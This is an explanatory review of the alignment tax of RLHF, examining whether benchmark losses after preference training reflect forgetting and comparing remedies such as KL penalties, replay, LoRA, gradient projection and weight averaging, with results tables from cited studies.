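# Reducing the alignment tax of RLHF by weight averaging and regularization

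## What is the alignment tax of RLHF, and is it a form of forgetting?

The alignment tax is the performance that a language model can lose on existing tasks when developers train it to follow human preferences. Raters may find the model more helpful and less harmful, while it gets worse at translating French or answering questions about a paragraph. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, measured this loss on a small open model and compared a range of methods for limiting it. Averaging the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from before and after preference training was one of the simplest methods, and it beat nearly all the others. Lin and colleagues also treated the loss as forgetting, which is a stronger claim than saying that scores fell and needs its own evidence.

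### The training stages

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pre-training, the model gains most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, then trains it on requests paired with good responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes last. In the standard version, described in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), people compare pairs of responses, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

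The reward model usually rests on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two scores r₁ and r₂ into the probability that people prefer the first response:

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

A response that scores one point above its rival should therefore win about 73% of the time.

Lin and colleagues use "RLHF" broadly, for any training towards human preferences, and they study three algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) has the model write responses, scores them with the reward model, and shifts the weights in small steps so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model. It trains on the preference pairs themselves and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with the model from before RLHF as the reference point. Their main experiments use rejection sampling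 fine-tuning, which is a loop:

1. Draw 2,048 prompts.
2. Have the current model write 32 responses to each prompt, 65,536 in all.
3. Score every response with the reward model and keep the best one for each prompt.
4. Fine-tune the current model on the 2,048 winners, then start again with the new model.

The full run had ten rounds. No step in the loop tests the model's translation or reading comprehension, so any damage to those skills goes uncorrected.

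### Defining the tax

Write θ₀ for the starting model, which has gone through instruction tuning but not RLHF, and θ for the RLHF model. If S is the score on some benchmark, then

alignment tax = S(θ₀) − S(θ)

and a positive number means a loss. This choice of baseline leaves out whatever instruction tuning had already cost. That omission could be large. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, gave further training to seven released chat models and measured the drift across a wide suite of abilities. In a controlled comparison, more instruction tuning cost 12.7% on average, while DPO cost between 2.4% and 2.7%. Those models had already had one round of instruction tuning from their makers, so the figures do not give the price of the first round. They do suggest that a tax measured from θ₀ may miss the more expensive step.

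Catastrophic forgetting, an older idea from neural network research, is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. The same weights serve many tasks, so an update that helps the new task can worsen performance on the old ones if nothing in the training protects them.

Since RLHF aims at reward, nobody can judge a remedy by the tax alone. A method that leaves the starting model untouched has no tax and no benefit either. Lin and colleagues therefore plot reward against benchmark scores and look for the reward–forgetting front: the set of models for which no other available model has both higher reward and less forgetting. Suppose a starting model has a reward of 5.0 and a reading score of 17, and three methods turn it into these invented models:

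| Model | Reward | Reading score | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.8 | 16 | 1 |
| B | 6.5 | 14 | 3 |
| C | 6.2 | 13 | 4 |

Models A and B are on the front, but C is not, because B has more reward and has forgotten less. Moving from A to B raises reward by 0.7 and lowers the reading score by two points, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what the developer wants. Most methods have a setting, such as the strength of a penalty, that yields a series of models as it varies, so it is more useful to compare the curves these models trace than to compare single models.

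### What happened to OpenLLaMA-3B

Lin and colleagues experimented mainly on OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model from 2023 with three billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. They chose it because training it took little compute and its pre-training data was public. They tuned it on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT, to get θ₀. They then ran RLHF with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, in which people had picked the better of two assistant responses.

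Three groups of benchmarks measure the tax. The "common sense" group consists of ARC (school science questions), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and RACE (a reading exam, despite the group's name). All three are multiple-choice and scored by accuracy. The reading comprehension group consists of SQuAD and DROP, which ask for a short answer drawn or worked out from a passage. They are scored by F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. The translation benchmark is the French-to-English task of WMT 2014, scored by BLEU, which measures overlap in short word sequences with a reference translation.

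As the reward rose during training, reading and translation performance kept falling, while common-sense accuracy rose at first and then fell. In the plots of the methods that Lin and colleagues compared, reading F1 lies between about 11 and 18 out of 100, common-sense accuracy lies between about 54% and 55%, and the translation axis runs from 5 to 30 BLEU. The tax on translation and reading was therefore substantial for this model, but common-sense accuracy changed by only about one percentage point, which is too little to support a firm conclusion.

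OpenAI had already seen similar regressions in InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following model, and tried to limit them by mixing pre-training data back in. The curves also show that, for reading and translation at least, performance fell further as reward rose.

### Lower scores and lost abilities

Lin and colleagues go straight from these curves to remedies because they consider the tax "inherently a catastrophic forgetting issue". They assume this, and the curves alone do not establish it. A score can also fall when a model keeps the underlying ability but answers in a different format or style, or declines to answer.

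A model's F1 score can fall even if it has forgotten nothing. If the reference answer is "1066", a model that replies "1066" scores 100. If it replies "It happened in 1066", only one word in four matches, and the score drops to 40. A correct sentence of ten words scores 18. Preference training that made answers fuller would therefore lower the reading score without removing any knowledge, and wordy answers may already be part of the reason a reading F1 never gets far above 18. The two groups of tests that compare free text with a reference moved a lot while the multiple-choice group barely moved, which suggests a change of style, though translation may simply be a more fragile skill in a small model. Refusals could also lower the scores, because a model that refuses to answer or breaks off mid-sentence fails a reading test whatever it has retained. Lin and colleagues noticed the model suddenly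 doing this when their PPO runs collapsed.

Part of the dispute is about definitions. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) defines forgetting as the reference model's average benchmark score minus the aligned model's. This makes the tax forgetting by definition, so no experiment could show otherwise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instead treats the two as competing explanations for a lost ability. If a few worked examples in the prompt bring the ability back, the guide calls the loss an alignment tax, meaning that training suppressed the ability. If even many examples fail, it calls the loss forgetting. The test is sensible and easy to run, but examples help most models, so the starting model must get them too as a control. Failure with examples is also only weak evidence of forgetting, since further training might still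 recover the ability.

Two recent studies show how much the form of the question matters. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the more striking because it concerns common sense, reports a loss of 3.0 percentage points on common-sense questions in all twelve fine-tuned variants of its models. This looked like a clear case of forgetting, but when the same questions were asked in a constrained answer format, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. That reversal is larger than the range of common-sense accuracy in the OpenLLaMA plots.

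Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, studied a setting closer to RLHF and found both kinds of loss in one experiment. Yuan trained a four-billion-parameter model with DPO, plus a term that keeps the preferred responses probable, and tested it on three tasks about financial filings. On the first, extracting details from a passage, measured accuracy fell to 61.6% partway through training, mostly because the model gave answers such as "1" where the key had "Item 1". Accuracy was 98.8% when the scoring treated these as equal. On the second, assigning each query one of five labels, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 63.6%. By the end, 10.6% of the outputs were invalid labels and another 25.8% were valid but wrong, so even counting every invalid label as correct would raise the score only to 74.2%. On the third, writing structured tool calls, the loss was 3.5 points.

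Even wrong answers do not prove that the ability is gone. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this with invented people, so that they knew exactly which facts the model had seen. They trained a model on 100,000 biographies and taught it to answer questions about them, then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half, whose answers the retraining could not supply. When they did this at the end of the second task, accuracy was 96%. The weights still held almost all of the facts, but the model no longer produced them when asked.

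Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how such a loss can arise and why some of it is real. They also used invented biographies, and chose new facts whose answers overlapped with those of only one of two old sets. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered even though training never showed those facts again, and then declined slowly. It collapsed because fine-tuning moved the internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction, towards the new answers, while the differences between them survived. This shift receded once the model had learned the new facts. But changes specific to individual facts kept building up, and these caused the lasting decline. Measuring recall at only one point in training therefore doesn't show how much of the lost knowledge is still in the model and how much has been erased.

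Neither biography experiment involved preference training, so they show what can happen inside a model but not whether it happened in OpenLLaMA-3B. That model's steady decline in reading and translation is weak evidence either way, because the rebound that Palit and colleagues saw depended on a particular kind of new data.

Alignment can also reduce performance without forgetting. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pre-training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, which lowered the average score on seven capability benchmarks by at most four points. The documents were part of the mix from early on, so there was no finished model whose abilities the training could overwrite.

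Forgetting is best treated as a working hypothesis about the alignment tax. The drop in scores is well established, but in comparable experiments some of it came from a change in answer format, and nobody has established how much of the OpenLLaMA drop reflects lost ability. The success of weight averaging does not settle the question, because moving back towards the starting weights could restore an old answering style just as well as an old skill.

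### Larger models and reasoning models

Whether RLHF imposes a tax seems to depend on the model, and early results suggested that size matters. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) reported that RLHF hurt Anthropic's small models on many evaluations. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on tests without worked examples and held steady on tests with them. Based on these results, one would expect a three-billion-parameter model to lose performance. But larger models could lose performance too. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, quoted in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025), stated that RLHF did not improve exam results and lowered them "without active effort".

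The evidence is mixed for reasoning models, which learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* found that they recall structured knowledge, which a model has to search through step by step, better than their base counterparts do. On plain factual questions, the evidence leans the other way. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) cite several studies in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* in which reasoning models made things up more often. Many of these models learn from answers that a program can check, not from human preferences, so neither result measures the alignment tax as Lin and colleagues use the term.

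Average scores can hide losses here too. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found many questions that a base model answered correctly and its fine-tuned version got wrong, even where the overall score had gone up. Individual answers also flipped between right and wrong from one checkpoint to the next, which looks more like unstable access to what the model had learned than like erasure of it.

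The broadest recent evidence on model size comes from Thede and colleagues, who tested models from 4 to 80 billion parameters and found no consistent relation between size and forgetting. Smaller models did lose more in a few areas, such as citing the right source, but the model family mattered at least as much as size. DPO caused little forgetting on average and sometimes recovered part of what models had lost in instruction tuning, but some models lost about 9% in performance across languages. After training on legal data, one 80-billion-parameter model gained 0.4% on a standard knowledge benchmark but lost 16.4% on multilingual tests. An English-only evaluation would have shown no tax in that model, and it would not have shown OpenLLaMA-3B's decline in translation.

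## How well do KL penalties, replay, LoRA and other limits on training work?

RLHF can damage skills that nobody thought to test, so a good remedy has to protect abilities the developer has not listed in advance. Most of the established methods try to do this by keeping the RLHF model close to the starting model θ₀, either in its weights or in its outputs. Lin and colleagues compared these methods on OpenLLaMA-3B and found that they all reduced both the alignment tax and the model's reward.

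### What each method holds fixed

Early stopping is the simplest of these limits. The developer saves the model at intervals during RLHF and uses an earlier version, which earns less reward but has also forgotten less. It doesn't protect any particular ability.

Weight penalties charge the model for moving its weights. Training maximizes

expected reward − λ‖θ − θ₀‖

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The L1 version adds up the absolute changes and tends to leave many weights exactly where they were. The L2 version works with squared changes, so it tolerates many small changes but discourages large ones. Lin and colleagues print a plus sign in front of the penalty, both here and for distillation. Taken literally, that would pay the model for moving away from θ₀, so it is surely a misprint.

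Knowledge distillation compares outputs instead. It subtracts

λ‖π_θ(x) − π_θ₀(x)‖²

from the reward, where π_θ(x) stands for the probabilities that the model gives to possible outputs for prompt x. Two models with very different weights can produce the same outputs, so distillation lets the weights move as long as behaviour on the training prompts stays the same.

The KL penalty also works on outputs, and it is a standard part of PPO. The reward for a response a becomes

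r(x, a) − η log [π_θ(a|x) / π_θ₀(a|x)]

If RLHF has made a response 100 times as probable as before, the natural logarithm of that ratio is 4.6, and a coefficient η of 0.1 subtracts 0.46 from the reward. The average of this log ratio over the model's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns only an addition to it:

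W = W₀ + BA

Here B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and their shared inner dimension is the rank. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, which has 16 million entries, LoRA trains 128,000 numbers at rank 16 and 4.1 million, about a quarter of the full count, at rank 512. LoRA limits the rank of the change but not its size, since the entries of B and A can grow freely during training.

Experience replay makes no reference to θ₀. It mixes some pre-training text into RLHF and adds a term that rewards the model for predicting it:

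expected reward + λ · E[log π_θ(pre-training text)]

This requires access to the pre-training data, which most developers do not publish.

### The pre-training mix in InstructGPT

OpenAI used both a KL penalty and replay to train InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a KL coefficient of 0.02 and a weight of 27.8 on the pre-training term. For every response the model wrote during reinforcement learning, it also trained on eight pre-training examples, about two million in all, which doubled the training time. With four examples per response, the model often got steadily worse at predicting pre-training text during training. Using 32 looked better to human raters in early tests but took several times as long.

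These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models with a few worked examples in the prompt:

| Model | SQuAD (F1) | DROP (F1) | French to English (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, pre-trained only | 69.8 | 35.3 | 39.9 |
| Instruction-tuned | 65.9 | 35.9 | 35.1 |
| PPO without the mix | 52.0 | 27.8 | 26.6 |
| PPO with the mix | 69.9 | 33.3 | 36.8 |

Ouyang and colleagues measured losses against GPT-3, but the instruction-tuned model is a baseline closer to the definition of the tax used here. Compared with that model, PPO alone lowered scores by 14 points on SQuAD and by more than eight on both DROP and translation. The mix eliminated the loss on SQuAD and translation and left a loss of about 2.5 points on DROP. Without worked examples in the prompt, though, translation stayed 2.6 points below the instruction-tuned score. These comparisons are approximate because the PPO runs started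 from a slightly different instruction-tuned model that had already seen some pre-training data. Still, the mix recovered most of the performance lost to PPO, and human raters liked the resulting models about as much as those trained with PPO alone.

A stronger KL penalty did not fully restore scores on SQuAD and DROP. Ouyang and colleagues tested this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model by removing the pre-training term and raising the KL coefficient as far as 2.0, a hundred times the default. Reward also dropped sharply. Human ratings were best with a coefficient of 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2.

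This is probably because the KL penalty applies only to the model's responses to the RLHF prompts, which came from OpenAI's customers and were almost all in English. The penalty doesn't directly limit changes in how the model translates from French, for example. Replay trains the model on a broad sample of text, so it covers skills that the prompts don't.

### The comparison on OpenLLaMA-3B

Lin and colleagues plotted reward against benchmark scores for every method, with several settings for each:

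| Method | What it limits | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Amount of training | After 2, 4, 6 and 8 of 10 rounds |
| L1 penalty | Weight change | Five strengths, 0.04 to 1 |
| L2 penalty | Weight change | Five strengths, 0.01 to 0.1 |
| Distillation | Output change | 0.00001, 0.001 and 0.1 |
| LoRA | Form of the weight change | Ranks 16 to 512 |
| KL penalty (PPO only) | Output change | 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 |
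| Replay | Loss of fit to pre-training text | 0.25 to 4 times the RLHF data |

With each method, settings that preserved more of the old abilities also lowered the reward. Weight averaging, which is adjusted by changing the ratio of old weights to new, gave a better trade-off between reward and forgetting than nearly all the alternatives.

When Lin and colleagues applied LoRA to just the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process each word position separately, only rank 512 gave a reasonable reward. Rank 16 was enough when they also adapted the attention blocks, which pass information between positions. How tightly LoRA constrains a model therefore depends on where it is applied as well as on its rank.

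Lin and colleagues tested the KL penalty only with PPO. A larger coefficient reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging gave much more reward for the same retention. They could not explore coefficients below 0.05 because the model collapsed before it reached its highest reward, a pattern they saw across more than 20 runs. Any PPO model they averaged had therefore presumably been trained with a KL penalty already, so the experiment shows more about adding averaging to a penalty than about using averaging instead.

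Replay was the strongest alternative to weight averaging. It differed clearly from averaging on two tasks, doing better on reading comprehension and worse on translation. It also did worse on common sense, but that result matters less because common-sense accuracy barely changed in the main comparison.

Lin and colleagues suspect that replay fell short because it covered so little of the pre-training data, but their figures for the share are too low. They put the largest dose at about 0.01% of the data in one place and 0.03% in another. The RLHF data came to 400 million tokens (words or pieces of words), which is about 0.03% of the 1.2 trillion tokens of pre-training data. The largest dose was four times that amount, or about 0.13%. This is still a tiny share, and their explanation may be right for translation, since text that pairs French with English is probably rare in the corpus. But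 replay can preserve a skill without covering much of the corpus if it includes enough examples of that skill. A small random sample can contain plenty of ordinary English prose, which would fit the good result on reading.

### How fair was the comparison?

Lin and colleagues used one small model and tested most of the alternatives to averaging at only three to five settings. They could try many averaging ratios with almost no extra compute, because averaging needs no retraining. An untested penalty strength might have done better, especially for distillation, where neighbouring tested values differ by a factor of 100.

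A less obvious problem is that not all the models learned from their own responses. The ordinary RLHF model, which was used in the average, did so in the live rejection sampling loop. For the penalties, distillation and LoRA, Lin and colleagues saved the winning responses from that run and fine-tuned θ₀ on them, so these models learned from text that another version of the model had written. Later experiments suggest that this difference can matter a great deal.

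Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion parameters on one task at a time and measured the change on others. The tasks were following precise instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and arithmetic puzzles (Countdown). They compared reinforcement learning, where a program checks the model's own answers, with fine-tuning on correct answers from a larger model. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points:

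| Target task | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: loss elsewhere | RL: gain | RL: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

A negative loss means a slight improvement. Reinforcement learning used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05, but removing it made little difference except when Llama models were trained on IFEval. Models trained with a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm improved less on the target tasks but also forgot little. Training the model on its own current outputs mattered most. Fine-tuning on answers the model had written before training began still caused severe forgetting, whereas fine-tuning on new answers it wrote for each pass through the data caused little or none.

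Live rejection sampling on OpenLLaMA-3B also draws fresh responses in every round, so it should cause fairly little forgetting, yet reading and translation performance kept falling. Training on a model's own outputs evidently does not eliminate the alignment tax. Chen and colleagues tested something similar to the saved responses by fine-tuning models on outputs collected during a reinforcement learning run. These models gained slightly less and forgot slightly more than models trained live. The saved responses in Lin and colleagues' comparison were therefore a real but probably modest handicap, and they seem unlikely to explain the whole lead of averaging.

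### Does distance from the starting model predict forgetting?

A method that limits the wrong kind of change will lower reward and do little to prevent forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for the kind of change that accompanies forgetting. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and tested each model on six unrelated benchmarks. They used no KL penalty. At equal performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten much less than the fine-tuned models.

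To find out why, they built a small experiment that they could repeat many times. A simple network had learned to classify pictures of clothing and to tell even from odd handwritten digits, where any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even one. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. For each candidate measure of change, they fitted a curve and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for:

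| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task, from old model to new | 0.96 |
| KL divergence on the new task, from new model to old | 0.93 |
| Weight change, squared and weighted by importance | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations (L2) | 0.55 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |

KL divergence measured only on the new task still predicted forgetting of the old one, though the relationship was looser in the language models, with an R² of 0.71. Weight change was a poor predictor, which fits the weak results of the L1 and L2 penalties on OpenLLaMA-3B. The distance a model moves in weight space does not determine how much it forgets.

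Shenfeld and colleagues also explain why reinforcement learning stays close to the old model. Suppose every answer is either right or wrong, and the old model answers correctly with probability Z. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps the right ones in their old proportions, the new model's KL divergence from the old one is −log Z, or 0.69 when half the answers were right. Any other model that gives only right answers has a larger divergence. Reinforcement learning reweights the model's own answers this way, and under certain conditions it reaches the perfect solution closest to the old model. Fine-tuning on someone else's answers can pull the model to a solution farther away. When they fine-tuned the small network on the correct labels closest to the old model, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

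The argument applies only partly to preference training. A reward model gives graded scores, so some other response usually scores a little higher, and the model being trained can keep gaining reward by moving further from its starting point. This may be why OpenLLaMA-3B continued to lose existing abilities even though it learned from its own responses.

Chen and colleagues tested the KL rule on their own models and found a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and forgetting, so a straight line would account for about 27% of the variation. The correlation is limited partly because divergences on different tasks are hard to compare. One Llama model had a divergence of 1,255 after fine-tuning on arithmetic puzzles and lost 24.2 points on other tasks, while another had a divergence of 39 after training on general knowledge and lost 34.6. Within each task, though, reinforcement learning had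 the lowest divergence and lost the fewest points in the two models for which they report these figures.

KL divergence is therefore a useful warning sign of forgetting when a developer compares training runs on the same task. The case for a KL penalty as a remedy is weaker. The penalty limits KL divergence, which correlates with forgetting, but it also limits reward, and the tradeoff was not good for either InstructGPT or OpenLLaMA-3B.

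### Removing only the harmful part of an update

All the penalties above resist change whether or not it does damage. Gradient projection tries to be more selective. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, take small sets of general-purpose examples and compute the gradient for each set: the direction in weight space that would most quickly increase the model's error on it. They then strip the safety update g of any movement along these directions:

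g′ = g − U(Uᵀg)

The columns of U are the reference directions, adjusted to be perpendicular to one another and have length one. If g is (3, 4) and the only reference direction is (1, 0), the projected update g′ is (0, 4). To a first approximation, a small step along g′ leaves the error on the reference examples unchanged. The directions shift as the model trains, so the method recalculates them every few steps.

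Sun and colleagues tested this on released chat models with seven or eight billion parameters, which they trained further to refuse harmful requests. Two of their ten benchmarks show the trade-off for Llama 3.1 8B with DPO. StrongReject measures resistance to harmful requests, and higher is better on both:

| Model | StrongReject | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 56.6 | 67.3 |
| DPO | 97.7 | 41.2 |
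| DPO with LoRA | 87.4 | 59.0 |
| DPO with general chat data | 57.3 | 64.5 |
| DPO with weight averaging | 73.2 | 63.4 |
| DPO with gradient projection | 85.9 | 63.8 |

Projection beat averaging on both measures here, though it did worse on a test of stereotyping (75.9 against 88.9). Sun and colleagues' headline figures, which average the relative changes on all ten benchmarks, are 24.9% for projection and 9.0% for weight averaging. These overstate projection's lead, because about 14 of the 16 points between them come from two benchmarks with very low starting scores. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, a rise from 1.90% to 3.05% counts as a 61% improvement. They also report only one averaged model for each training method, not results across different averaging ratios.

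The same experiments also tested LoRA and replay. LoRA protected Llama's instruction following under DPO, but when DPO came after a round of safety fine-tuning, the IFEval score fell to 16.8 with LoRA and 43.3 without it. Qwen scored slightly lower with LoRA than without it after DPO alone (61.6 against 63.2) and far lower after both stages (29.4 against 51.9). LoRA therefore does not reliably prevent forgetting, as one might expect of a method that does not limit the size of the change. Mixing in 10,000 general chat examples preserved instruction following but removed almost all of the safety gain. This replay differs from OpenAI's because the added examples also showed the model how to respond to users, so they may have competed directly with the safety data.

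Projection took 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 4 hours 5 minutes for mixing in data and 1 hour 49 minutes for ordinary fine-tuning. A couple of hundred reference examples per direction were enough, but the choice of examples mattered. Under DPO, Qwen's score on SimpleQA fell from 3.33% to 1.57%. Projection brought it back to only 1.94% when helpfulness data was the only reference, but to 3.17% with data about truthfulness. The method protects the abilities that the developer samples, and Sun and colleagues did not test whether it would protect one missing from the reference examples, such as translation.

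## What does averaging the weights before and after RLHF gain, and what does it cost?

Penalties, replay and gradient projection change the training, so a developer who picks a poor setting has to train again. Weight averaging avoids this because it is done after RLHF.

### How to average two models

The averaged model has the weights

(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ

where the averaging ratio α is the share of the RLHF model. A ratio of 0 returns the starting model and a ratio of 1 returns the RLHF model. Take an invented model with only two weights, which RLHF moves from (2, 1) to (3, 2). With α = 0.2, the first weight becomes 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2, and the second becomes 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. A real model needs the same sum for each of its billions of weights. Lin and colleagues averaged only the linear layers, which are the large matrices inside the attention and MLP blocks.

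Averaging the weights needs no training data or gradients, and it can run without a GPU. One RLHF run can therefore produce many models, each with a different balance of reward and forgetting set by the averaging ratio. Most of the extra work is testing these models. The chosen model is the same size as the two original models and takes the same compute to run.

Lin and colleagues credit the method to two 2022 papers by Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* averaged the weights of a pre-trained model and its fine-tuned version, to preserve accuracy on data unlike the fine-tuning data. *Model soups* averaged the weights of several fine-tuned versions of one model. Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF is closer to the first approach.

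### Why averaged weights need not give averaged performance

Averaging the weights of two models that behave identically can produce a useless model. Suppose a two-weight model multiplies its input by the first weight and then by the second. The starting weights (2, 1) double the input, and so do the weights (−2, −1), but their average, (0, 0), turns every input into zero.

Something similar happens in large models. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different tasks and averaged them in pairs. Models fine-tuned on logic puzzles scored 86.2 alone and 30.8 on average after merging. With reinforcement learning, the score fell from 85.2 to 37.8. The merged models did worse than the mean of the two original models' scores, which would have been about 43 even if the other model in each pair had solved no puzzles.

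Averaging works when the two models have linear mode connectivity, meaning that the error stays low along the straight line between their weights. According to *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025), models that share a training path can usually be mixed with negligible loss. Models from different bases first need their neurons matched, because different neurons can represent the same feature. An RLHF model is trained directly from θ₀, so this pair is a favourable case. Ren and colleagues' models also shared a base, but each was then trained separately.

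The size of the weight change probably matters too. In their mathematics experiments, Ren and colleagues measured a total weight change of 6.5 for fine-tuning on fixed answers, 2.36 for fine-tuning on the model's own selected answers, and 0.78 for reinforcement learning. But size isn't the only factor, since random changes as large as those from merging did little harm, while merging in a model fine-tuned on another task did a lot of harm.

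### The advice to use α = 0.2

Lin and colleagues recommend an averaging ratio of 0.2, which they say consistently reduces the alignment tax without hurting alignment. By their formula, the averaged model is 20% the RLHF model and 80% the model before RLHF, so it would have to keep the whole alignment gain with four-fifths of the weight change undone. This is surprising, and it fits poorly with their own finding that all the remedies, including averaging, lowered the reward.

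In the formula, α is the weight on the RLHF model, and the appendix describes the average as starting at the instruction-tuned model and ending at the RLHF model. As written, then, an α of 0.2 means 20% of the RLHF model. The advice would be easy to believe if the experiments had instead used α as the weight on the instruction-tuned model, but the written description doesn't support that reading.

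The main reason to doubt that 0.2 is the RLHF share is a test with GPT-4 as the judge. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers a model's responses to those of GPT-4. Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model trained with DPO, won 8.10% of comparisons before averaging and 9.32% after averaging at 0.2 with a separate ratio for each group of layers. A second Zephyr model rose from 11.3% to 11.5%. If 0.2 is the RLHF share, the judge slightly preferred these models after most of their preference training had been removed. That could happen if the original training had gone too far, but it would be a remarkable result and deserved more comment than it got. It remains unclear whether α is the share of the weights from before or after RLHF. Anyone who wants to use the number can check the released code or measure the reward at both 0.2 and 0.8.

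### A test on models with little tax

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran an early independent test in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*. They trained three models with DPO on about 61,000 preference pairs, then averaged each one's weights with those of its starting model. Two of the starting models were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen1.5. The third was LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained on preferences, so DPO was a second round of preference training for that model.

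They used twelve benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and reading, plus a check for responses that switch to the wrong language. The table shows the average of these scores and the length-adjusted AlpacaEval score. OnDARE is their own method.

| Model and measure | Start | DPO | Linear average | OnDARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B, benchmarks | 41.8 | 41.8 | 42.0 | 42.3 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B, AlpacaEval | 3.99 | 4.79 | 3.83 | 4.84 |
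| Qwen1.5-7B, benchmarks | 57.3 | 58.4 | 58.2 | 59.5 |
| Qwen1.5-7B, AlpacaEval | 10.71 | 11.66 | 10.01 | 11.94 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, benchmarks | 57.7 | 58.0 | 56.8 | 59.3 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, AlpacaEval | 22.92 | 24.10 | 24.12 | 24.94 or 25.67 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that one-off averaging reduces the alignment tax but also lowers reward. The AlpacaEval results give some support to the claim about reward. Averaging changed the scores by −0.96, −1.65 and +0.02, and left both Qwen models scoring lower than they did before RLHF. The judge's scores vary by about 0.5 from one grading to the next, so a difference between two scores is uncertain by roughly 0.7, and only the drop of 1.65 is clearly larger than that.

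The first half is harder to accept, because DPO caused no alignment tax on average. It left the benchmark average unchanged in one model and raised it in the other two, and averaging the weights then changed it by +0.2, −0.2 and −1.2. Individual skills did sometimes follow the expected pattern of loss and recovery. In the smallest model, the score for calling software functions fell from 70.8 to 67.5 under DPO, and averaging brought it back to 70.5. The same model's reading score fell from 52.2 to 50.8 and did not recover. LLaMA's drop of 1.2 is less alarming than it looks, because more than half of it comes from the test for staying in the right language, where the averaged model got 11 more of 244 responses wrong.

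The experiment is therefore a weak test of what averaging does for a model with a large alignment tax, such as OpenLLaMA-3B. It also doesn't show how results change with the merging weight, because Lu and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 but report only one result per method. It does show that averaging can lower reward with almost no benefit when DPO has done little damage.

### Merging at every training step

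Lu and colleagues reasoned that a single average can only trade between two finished models, while merging during training could steer the model somewhere better. Their OnDARE optimizer replaces the ordinary update with

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + (1 − μ)F(Δ) + μF(τ)

Here Δ is the step the ordinary optimizer would take, and τ is the change instruction tuning made to the pre-trained model. F keeps each entry with a fixed probability and sets the rest to zero. The merging weight μ (written α in the original) is different from the averaging ratio. If Δ is 0.001 and τ is 0.02 for one weight, F keeps both entries, and μ is 0.1, then the weight moves by 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.0029.

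This is only loosely a form of averaging. Averaging with θ₀ pulls the model back towards θ₀, but adding τ pushes it further in the direction of instruction tuning, regardless of its current weights. Lu and colleagues arrived at the formula as an approximation after finding that an exact merge at every step made training unstable.

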